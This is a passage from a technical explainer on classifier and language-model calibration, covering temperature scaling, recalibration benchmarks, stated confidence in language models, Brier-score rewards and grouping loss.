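Even temperature scaling can change which cases go to review. With more than two classes, it preserves the order of classes within a case but can change the order of cases by confidence. Suppose one scan has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.42 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their highest probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54, so the first scan now has the lower confidence. A team that reviews only the scan with lower confidence would switch from the second to the first.

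### When the calibration set contains no errors

The fit is easy to compute because the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. If the classifier mislabels at least one example in the calibration set, Mattei and Loureiro show that exactly one temperature minimises the loss. A program can find this temperature by repeatedly halving an interval.

If the classifier labels every case in the calibration set correctly, however, lowering the temperature always lowers the loss. Fitting therefore pushes the temperature towards 0 and every confidence value towards 1. It is much more likely that the calibration set was too small to contain an error than that the classifier never errs. In that case, the method has made a possibly overconfident classifier completely certain. A classifier with 98% accuracy will make no errors on 50 calibration cases about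 36% of the time.

One fix is to require T to be at least 1, so that recalibration can't raise the confidence. This also prevents it from correcting underconfidence, but that matters little with so few data. Another fix is to smooth the labels slightly, as if the calibration set contained a small fraction of an error. Platt used softened labels in 1999 to reduce overfitting.

### Changing the training instead

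Some methods, such as label smoothing, try to prevent overconfidence during training. Label smoothing changes the targets the network learns from. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is 0.01 instead of 0. Raising the network's confidence above 0.91 on training cases it already gets right then no longer reduces the loss. But a network that learned these targets perfectly would give a confidence of only 0.91 to cases that are certain.

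Focal loss multiplies the log loss of each case by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the correct class and γ is a number such as 2. Cases that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore count for little. Focal loss is not a proper score. With two classes and γ = 2, if the true probability is 0.9, a forecast of about 0.69 minimises the expected loss. Both methods push the network towards underconfidence to offset the overconfidence caused by overfitting, but the correction may be too small or too large. Temperature scaling can correct the remaining miscalibration, with a T below 1 if the network has become underconfident.

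Ensembles average the probabilities from several networks trained separately. If three networks give a label probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, the average is 0.73, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Averaging can also make the predicted labels more accurate, which temperature scaling can't do, but it requires training and running every network. Other approaches add a measure of calibration error to the training loss or penalize confident predictions.

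A simpler change is to stop training at a different point. Guo and colleagues tracked a network on CIFAR-100 whose log loss on new images got worse late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have given better probabilities before recalibration but a less accurate classifier, and recalibration could have improved only the probabilities. Berta and colleagues therefore proposed the rule mentioned earlier, which is to choose the stopping point by the loss after temperature scaling. Training can then prioritize discrimination, because temperature scaling corrects calibration afterwards and takes a fraction of a second to fit.

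## How miscalibrated classifiers are and how much recalibration helps

How much recalibration helps depends on how miscalibrated the classifier was initially, which varies widely between types of classifier. The calibration of neural networks has also changed over time. Researchers found them well calibrated in 2005 and overconfident in 2017, but by 2021 the newest image models were well calibrated again.

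### Classifiers before deep learning

In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared different learning algorithms' predicted probabilities with the true ones. For a poster of the same title, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) had tested seven algorithms on seven problems, with 2,000 models on each problem.

"Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning" found that Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while boosted trees pushed theirs away from these extremes and so were underconfident. Bagged trees, which average many decision trees, and neural networks had neither bias.

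Boosting trains a sequence of decision trees and gives extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. The score for a class is the weighted share of trees that vote for it. Later trees concentrate on the hard cases and do worse on the easy ones, so the trees seldom all agree, even on an obvious case. This makes the reliability diagram S-shaped, which is the shape Platt scaling corrects.

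*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), a separate paper by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, measures the gain from recalibration on eight two-class problems. Platt scaling lowered the average log loss of boosted trees from 0.484 to 0.380, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.381. They also varied the size of the calibration set from 32 cases to 8,192. Even very small sets helped, and Platt scaling beat isotonic regression when the set had fewer than about 2,000 cases. After recalibration, the boosted trees gave better probabilities than any other method they had tried, including neural networks, so a poorly calibrated classifier can still be the best one to start from.

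Training the boosted trees to minimise log loss directly gave an average log loss of 0.499 on new cases, worse than with no correction at all. This happened because the trees soon separated the two classes perfectly in the training data and drove their predictions to 0 and 1. Deep networks later turned out to have much the same problem.

### Deep networks in 2017

Guo and colleagues measured the ECE of networks that classify images and documents, using 15 bins. Before recalibration it was typically between 4% and 10%. One of the worst was a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the set of small photographs in 100 classes:

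| Recalibration method | ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 16.53% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% |
| Bayesian binning into quantiles | 5.46% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed more than nine tenths of the measured calibration error, while matrix scaling overfitted and increased it. In the 15 image experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 and was within 0.7 percentage points of the lowest in the other five. Binned ECE can hardly resolve differences that small, so it is safer to say that no other method clearly beat temperature scaling than to say, as Guo and colleagues do, that it outperformed them all.

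They also looked for causes of miscalibration. Making a ResNet deeper or wider lowered its error rate but raised its ECE. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was less used by then, and calibration kept improving as they added more of it, well past the amount that was best for accuracy. They attribute the miscalibration to the overfitting of log loss described earlier.

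Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality" and leave it to future work to explain why these trends affect calibration. They varied one factor at a time, which is better evidence than comparing old networks with new ones, but they did so on too few networks to show that larger or more accurate networks must be badly calibrated.

### Newer image models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether the trend had continued by measuring 180 image models from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which is built on convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets use. These families were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, and their calibration also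 worsened less on altered images.

Model size does not explain the difference. Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues would have predicted, but they were also more accurate. At any given accuracy, some families were better calibrated than others. The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the difference either. After temperature scaling, one ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 0.0182 on 12.8 million and 0.0185 on 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters most, but this remains a conjecture because they reached it by elimination and the families also differ in other ways, such as how they were trained.

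They also found that the measure can create or reverse a trend. Chance inflates binned ECE more for less accurate models, especially with many bins. Among the ResNets they tested, the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending on the number of bins. The differences between model families are better supported, because they also appeared in the Brier score and log loss.

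For a user who can refer doubtful cases, accuracy mattered more than these differences in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate one had the lower total cost unless users referred more than about 70% of cases.

### Nearly 2,000 tests of recalibration

Dozens of recalibration methods now exist, and papers that compare them often contradict each other. CalArena (Berta and colleagues, May 2026) tested the methods on 1,791 combinations of a dataset and a trained classifier. Of these, 1,750 use tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications, and 41 use images.

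A recalibration method can be scored by how much it lowers the Brier score on test cases. In the running example, temperature scaling lowers the Brier score from 0.2075 to 0.2028, an improvement of 0.0047. As explained earlier, any gain must come from better calibration, and any damage to discrimination counts against the method.

ECE can fall even when recalibration makes a classifier's predictions worse. On two-class tasks with older tabular models, histogram binning with equal-mass bins reduced ECE more than any other method but had the worst effect on the Brier score. On ImageNet, it reduced ECE by 2.8 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 74 points. Accuracy probably fell because Berta and colleagues used ten bins for each class. The top bin for "goldfish" then holds a tenth of all images, but only one image in a thousand shows a goldfish, so the method can't give any image a goldfish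 probability much above 1%.

The table gives the average improvement in Brier score for each part of the benchmark. The last column gives the number of methods that did worse on average than no recalibration.

| Task | Experiments | Best method | Its improvement | Temperature scaling | Worse than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, older tabular models | 832 | Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0024 | 2 of 19 |
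| Two classes, newer tabular models | 314 | Quadratic scaling | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 3 of 19 |
| Two classes, images | 13 | Venn–Abers | 0.0348 | 0.0281 | 0 of 19 |
| Several classes, older tabular models | 520 | CatBoost | 0.0065 | 0.0041 | 5 of 19 |
| Several classes, newer tabular models | 84 | Splines | 0.0003 | −0.0002 | 14 of 19 |
| Several classes, images | 20 | Structured matrix scaling | 0.0517 | 0.0409 | 2 of 19 |
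| 1,000 classes, images | 8 | Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.0042 | 0.0032 | 4 of 9 |

Image networks with up to a few hundred classes gained roughly ten times as much from recalibration as tabular models. Some of that gain reflects the choice of networks, because the collection includes many of the overconfident designs from around 2017. The tabular averages are uncertain because the gain varies so much between datasets. The average of 0.0036, for example, has a margin of error of 0.0039.

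Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by winrate, the share of competitors that a method beats in an experiment, averaged over experiments. This keeps a few datasets with huge gains from determining the ranking. With two classes, the leaders were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration, followed by splines. Quadratic scaling adds a squared term to Platt scaling on the log-odds. With more classes, structured matrix scaling came first, ahead of structured vector scaling (which has separate parameters for each class but none linking different classes) and ordinary vector scaling.

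Berta and colleagues invented quadratic scaling and the two structured methods, which is a reason for some caution about their ranking. They ran every method with fixed settings, and careful tuning might have helped some competitors. But they have published the code and the predictions, so anyone can check the ranking. The broader pattern also doesn't depend on their own methods, since smooth curves generally beat bins and steps. Centred isotonic regression, which joins the steps with straight lines, had a higher winrate than ordinary isotonic regression.

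### When recalibration hurts

In CalArena, recalibration did harm in three kinds of cases. One was when a flexible method had too little regularization. On the multiclass image tasks, matrix scaling without a penalty raised the Brier score by 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Structured matrix scaling, which uses penalties, raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

Some two-class methods worsened the calibration of the ImageNet networks when applied to each of the 1,000 classes in turn. These were ordinary and centred isotonic regression and both kinds of histogram binning. Platt scaling on the log-odds still helped, though less than scaling with a single temperature. Structured matrix scaling was too slow to run on ImageNet.

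The third was a classifier with little miscalibration to correct. On the newer tabular models with several classes, leaving the probabilities unchanged gave a better average result than 14 of the 19 recalibration methods, including temperature scaling.

The choice of score can also hide harm from recalibration. On the image tasks with several classes, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.042 but made log loss worse by 0.12, because it can return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The log loss result matters to users with extreme decision thresholds, such as doctors screening for a rare and dangerous disease.

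### Why another study ranks the methods differently

Four months before CalArena, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, January 2026) tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers. All the tasks were binary classification on tabular data, from the same collection that Berta and colleagues used for the newer tabular models. Venn–Abers prediction reduced log loss the most, by 14.2% on average. Beta calibration came second at 13.7% and helped most often, in 67% of cases. Platt scaling reduced log loss by 9.8% on average but helped in only half of the cases.

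The two studies' results agree on beta calibration but differ on Platt scaling and Venn–Abers prediction. In CalArena, Platt scaling was among the best two-class methods, while Venn–Abers prediction barely improved tabular classifiers.

The disagreement about Platt scaling probably comes from using different inputs to the formula. Manokhin and Grønhaug cite the scikit-learn version, which, according to Berta and colleagues, works on the probabilities themselves. That version also did poorly in Berta and colleagues' tests. On the newer two-class tabular models, it improved the Brier score by 0.0005, compared with 0.0025 for Platt scaling on the log-odds. In simulations, *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) also found that the traditional version performed poorly and that switching to log-odds largely fixed the problem.

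How well Venn–Abers prediction does in a comparison depends on the models and the score used. Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak classifiers such as naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, which tended to have a higher log loss than a constant forecast of the class frequencies. Berta and colleagues took only strong models from this collection. An average percentage change in log loss gives a lot of weight to large improvements in very poor classifiers, while a winrate ignores the margin of each win. Venn–Abers prediction is good at improving very poor classifiers because it avoids probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. It also had the largest average gain on CalArena's two-class image tasks, where the original networks were badly overconfident.

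Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that three of the strongest classifiers (TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine) ranked better on log loss without recalibration than with it. But they took the calibration cases out of the training data, so each recalibrated classifier had also learned from fewer cases. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of recalibration from the effect of the smaller training set. CalArena avoids this problem by comparing the same trained classifier before and after recalibration, so its figures measure the effect of the recalibration function alone. Manokhin and Grønhaug's results are closer to what a team with a fixed supply of labelled data would get.

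Isotonic regression can rank higher under a different metric. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) recommends it over Platt scaling for most uses because its ECE was 22% better on average. Isotonic regression also does better in CalArena when methods are scored by ECE. On the older two-class tabular models, it reduced ECE by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for Platt scaling on the log-odds, but Platt scaling improved the Brier score more.

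### Choosing a method

The number of classes narrows the choice first, and the amount of calibration data then determines how flexible the method can be.

| Classes | A few hundred calibration cases | Several thousand or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Platt scaling on the log-odds | Beta calibration, quadratic scaling or splines |
| 3 to 10 | Temperature scaling or structured vector scaling | Structured matrix scaling or splines |
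| About 100 | Temperature scaling | Structured matrix scaling |
| 1,000 | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling or structured vector scaling |

The right-hand column follows the CalArena rankings. Berta and colleagues give no separate rankings for small calibration sets, so the left-hand column is more of a judgement, based on the number of parameters and the early experiments with boosted trees. Splines were at least as good as structured matrix scaling on tabular datasets with three classes but fell behind as the number of classes grew. The rankings also concern the whole vector of probabilities, so a user who needs only the confidence in the predicted label has less reason to use a more complex method than temperature scaling.

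A small technical choice, such as which input to use, can matter as much as the recalibration method. Vector scaling never improved the ImageNet networks when applied to the raw logits. It did much better when applied to the logarithms of the probabilities, roughly matching the original networks' Brier scores. Log-probabilities are the safer input, because Berta and colleagues found no case in which they were significantly worse.

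An overconfident image network will probably gain a lot from recalibration, while a strong tabular model may gain nothing, and the labelled cases used to recalibrate it might be more useful as training data. Users can check whether recalibration helps on their own data by comparing the Brier score or log loss with and without it on fresh cases, but this takes more cases than one might expect. In the running example, the true improvement is about 0.0047, and with 1,000 test cases chance alone can shift the measured improvement by about 0.004 in either direction. Most of the average gains on tabular data in CalArena were smaller than that.

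## Confidence values from language models

An image classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list. A language model writes free text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step a softmax gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. None of these numbers is the probability that the finished answer is right, so anyone who wants a confidence value for the answer has to construct one.

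### Token probabilities, agreement and stated numbers

Token probabilities work well when the whole answer is a single token. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by giving the letter B a probability of 0.7, its probability for answer B is 0.7. In free text, however, a probability applies to one particular wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the model's probability for Paris is 0.7, but no single wording has that probability. A common shortcut is to average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but the average is not the probability of any event.

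Token probabilities are also less useful as confidence values when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually determines the answer, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to write that answer after that reasoning, so they are high even when the reasoning is wrong.

Confidence can also be estimated from agreement among repeated samples, which does not depend on how each answer is worded. Nakkiran and colleagues ask each question 50 times, group the answers that mean the same, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. This is the confidence that the most common answer is right, and a user who asked only once may have seen a different answer. The method also requires 50 runs per question.

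The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number with its answer. This works even when a company hides its model's token probabilities. The prompt defines the event the number refers to, such as the answer being right or the model solving a problem it hasn't tried yet. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may partly reflect how the prompt was phrased.

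Token probabilities and stated confidence from the same model can differ a lot in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For one model, the AUROC was 0.72 with token probabilities and 0.50, the same as a coin toss, with stated confidence.

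### Why a pretrained model can be calibrated about meaning

A model has next-token calibration if 70% of the tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 come next, and likewise for other probabilities. Pretraining minimises log loss on predicting the next token in existing text. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 among the evidence that pretrained models have this property. They also cite a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, which found that calibration on multiple-choice questions can improve with model size.

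Nakkiran and colleagues call the calibration of whole answers semantic calibration. It means that when the largest group of sampled answers with the same meaning holds 70% of the samples, that group is right 70% of the time. The pretraining objective does not include this property, and it is not obvious why a model that predicts words well should have it.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation builds on the result of Błasiok and colleagues that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs would lower a proper loss. Suppose answers that differ only in wording are grouped together, and on certain questions a model's largest group holds 70% of its answers but is right only 60% of the time. Making every wording in that group less likely on these questions, until the group's share is 60%, would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove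 that, for any way of grouping answers, the confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

The adjustment is not always easy to learn, because a model that writes one token at a time has to start making it at the first token. To do that, the model needs to estimate, before it has written anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". This is an estimate of the model's own behaviour, not of whether the answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates at every step needs only a small extra circuit to make the adjustment. They do not prove that training will find it, and they present this part of the account as a conjecture.

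The experiments support the theory fairly well. In more than 650 tests on mathematics and factual questions, nearly all the pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. When an add-on predicted poorly, the model tended to be badly calibrated, as the theory predicts. This is the most specific evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one family of models and one set of school mathematics problems.

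This account may also explain why pretrained language models are more uniformly calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving.

### What reinforcement learning and reasoning undo

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever answers earn a reward. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is not a proper score for the model's probabilities. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and its only rival has a 40% chance. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers in those proportions. Doing so earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always giving the first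 answer earns 0.6. If a model maximises its reward, its answers therefore agree 100% of the time but are right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also describes how this training tends to put most of the probability on a single output.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the language model Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss were fairly well calibrated. The third, trained further on preferences between pairs of answers with a method that doesn't use a proper loss, was significantly miscalibrated. Many of the other post-trained models they tested were overconfident too. Under their theory, such training removes the reason to expect good calibration but doesn't necessarily ruin it.

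Step-by-step reasoning harms calibration even without reinforcement learning. A model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the adjustment is no longer easy to learn. Pretrained models that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics problems. In school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause. Reasoning first is still better for a user who only wants the right answer.

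Temperature scaling on labelled questions can restore some of the lost calibration, and Mattei and Loureiro cite two methods for language models that build on this technique.

### Models released in 2026

Today's leading models have been trained with reinforcement learning and mostly reason before they answer, so we can't conclude from this account that they are calibrated. Most published measurements use stated confidence. The table draws on *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026).

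| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Share right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions about financial documents | 98% | 83% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same questions | 92% | 89% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming the author of a text | 17% | 27% | Desai and colleagues |

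The model's error was largest on the conjectures. In August 2026 Khaitan and colleagues had the model list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. They later excluded 13 that were already solved or badly posed. The probabilities for the other 87 implied about 54 successes, but the model settled nine. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 10% would have had a Brier score of 0.093.

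Choosing the problems it was most optimistic about does not explain the model's overconfidence. Calibration has to hold at each stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster would not look overconfident even if only its high forecasts were kept. A fairer objection is that the model had to forecast whether it would succeed within one or two working sessions, while the actual effort was not fixed in advance. This difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

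The model's confidence values were more useful for ranking the problems than as probabilities. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% confidence, compared with five of the other 70.

Sánchez asked 41 questions three times each and had the models state a confidence from 0 to 100. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 every time. Calculated from the published confidence bands, its ECE is 0.16 and that of Claude Fable 5 is about 0.05. Even for Fable 5, only 13 of the 20 answers with a stated confidence of 80 to 89 were correct. The sample is small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so part of the measured overconfidence may come from the grading.

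Fable 5.2 was underconfident when Desai and colleagues showed it a text and asked who wrote it. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Since its average stated confidence over all answers was 17%, the average within that quarter was at most 68%. Someone who took a stated 30% to mean "probably wrong" would badly misjudge the risk to an anonymous author. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident. It gave the highest average confidence of the five models tested but correctly attributed only 5% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews.

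ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% (0.1875). These scores reflect accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer, so its confidence values carry information about which answers were right.

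*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests language models on filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12, Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, and the older Gemini 3 had 0.27.

No single figure can summarize how well current models are calibrated, because they are overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. Users therefore need measurements on questions like their own.

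### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a right-or-wrong reward causes part of the problem, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with each answer and use

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The second term is the Brier score. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right. The average rewards are as follows.

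| What the model does | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I don't know", with confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses and states 95% | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Guesses and states 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing and does not depend on the stated confidence. With the Brier term added, guessing still increases the expected reward, but only if the model reports low confidence in the guess.

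An answer with probability p of being right, given with stated confidence q, gets an average reward of p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues prove this for the Brier score and for similar bounded proper scores. Log loss doesn't work because its penalties are too large. Under log loss, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.31 with an honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would get 0. The model would get a higher average reward by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

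They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs:

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tasks | ECE on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

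The right-or-wrong reward lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, but only because the model was right more often. The ECE and Brier score both equal the model's error rate of 0.37, which means its confidence was nearly 100% for every answer. The Brier term removed almost all of the calibration error on the training task and more than half on the other tasks, where the remaining ECE of 0.21 is still large. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the Brier term cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

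Training with the Brier term can reduce accuracy, although in theory it should not. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an accuracy in mathematics of 59.5% after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 52.1% with the Brier term. The theorem describes the best possible model, and training may stop well short of it.

Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two values when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For the Llama model, accuracy recovered to 56.7% and the ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.25. For Qwen3-8B on tasks unlike its training data, the ECE was 0.48 with the right-or-wrong reward, 0.22 with the Brier term and 0.17 with the new method.

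Some of this gain may come from a bias toward lower confidence. The extra penalties grow with the stated confidence, so the whole reward is no longer proper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 40%. This bias helps while models are overconfident, much as label smoothing does for image networks, but it would make a better-calibrated model underconfident.

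### Checking a product sold as calibrated

Several companies now sell decision models, which choose from a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) presents them as a faster, cheaper and better-calibrated alternative for routine choices such as filtering spam. Some providers say the probabilities are calibrated.

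In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues tested this in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* by asking five decision models whether each of 9,852 texts, mostly responses by language models, contained a particular kind of error, such as an invented fact or a claim its source didn't support. For comparison, they used GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary language model that stated its probabilities.

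Four of the five decision models had an ECE between 0.083 and 0.136, so they were better calibrated than the language model, GPT-6 Sol (0.157). The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, had an ECE of 0.187. All five were worse calibrated than the classifier in the running example (0.06). The ranking stayed the same with other bins and with a correction for noise. Liu and colleagues also fitted calibration slopes to the probability of an error in the text. For 21 of the 25 combinations of decision model and error type, the slope was below 1, which indicates that the probabilities were too extreme.

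They also measured how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, which is useful but moderate.

Finally, they counted the errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or more, which a user would be least likely to catch. These were 10% to 30% of all errors for four of the decision models, 47% for GPT-6 Luna and 69% for GPT-6 Sol. The share depends partly on how often a model is that confident. Cloudflare's model, clef, had the lowest share partly because only a quarter of its verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For GPT-6 Luna, 65% of verdicts did, and 23% of those were wrong, more than twice the 10% maximum expected if its confidence values were well calibrated.

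The decision models' overconfidence depended more on the kind of text than on the model. Differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation, and differences between models for 15%. When GPT-6 Luna checked responses against their sources, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. A provider's general claim that its model is calibrated is therefore little help to a buyer with one particular task.

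The confidence values were still useful for choosing which cases to refer in some settings. On the same source-checking task, Perplexity's model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and on sound responses) of 82.7%. Referring its least confident 20% of cases to a second decision model raised this to 84.6%, or to 84.2% when Liu and colleagues used separate data to choose the percentage referred. For responses that contradicted themselves, no referral rate they tried improved on the best single model.

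## What calibration on average leaves out: groups, changed conditions and disputed labels

The decision models' overconfidence depended mostly on the kind of text they judged. Calibration averages over such differences, so a classifier can be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every group of cases that a user cares about. It can also become miscalibrated when the cases change. If experts disagree about the labels, it isn't clear what good calibration means.

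### One stated risk, two real ones

Suppose a model gives each of 400 patients a 30% risk of a disease, and 120 of them have it. The model is perfectly calibrated. But 100 of the 200 smokers have the disease (50%), compared with 20 of the 200 non-smokers (10%), so the model understates the risk for smokers and overstates it for non-smokers.

Doctors who treat at risks above 20% will treat all 400 patients, for a net benefit of 0.125, compared with 0.1875 if they treated only the smokers. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because labelling everyone "healthy" is right 70% of the time and knowing who smokes could not raise that figure.

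Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measure what is missing with a three-way split of the expected score:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The grouping loss is the variance of the real risks among cases with the same stated risk. Here both groups' real risks are 0.2 away from the stated 0.3, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is what would remain if every stated risk equalled the case's real risk. Here it is the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.17. The calibration loss is 0, so the total is 0.21. The refinement error of the earlier sections is the sum of the grouping and irreducible losses, so a developer can't tell from it whether the disease is hard to predict or the model leaves out useful information.

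Nobody observes an individual's real risk, only whether the patient has the disease. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower limit on the grouping loss from group averages:

1. Sort the cases into bins by stated probability.
2. On one half of the data, fit a decision tree that splits each bin into regions with different outcome frequencies.
3. On the other half, compute the frequency in each region and the variance of these frequencies within each bin.
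4. Subtract the variance that chance would produce, and the variance that arises because a bin mixes slightly different stated probabilities.

The result is only a lower limit because real risks can also vary within a region. Suppose age matters as well in the example, with 100 patients in each combination:

| | Smokers over 60 | Younger smokers | Non-smokers over 60 | Younger non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
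| Real risk | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The full grouping loss is now 0.046, and splitting by smoking still finds 0.04 of it. A worse split would find less.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. After isotonic regression, one network was calibrated on average on these pictures, but it was strongly overconfident on one part of them and underconfident on the rest. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss only on topics it hadn't been trained on. Average calibration may therefore be a fair guide to familiar cases, although a lower limit near zero doesn't rule out a larger grouping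 loss.

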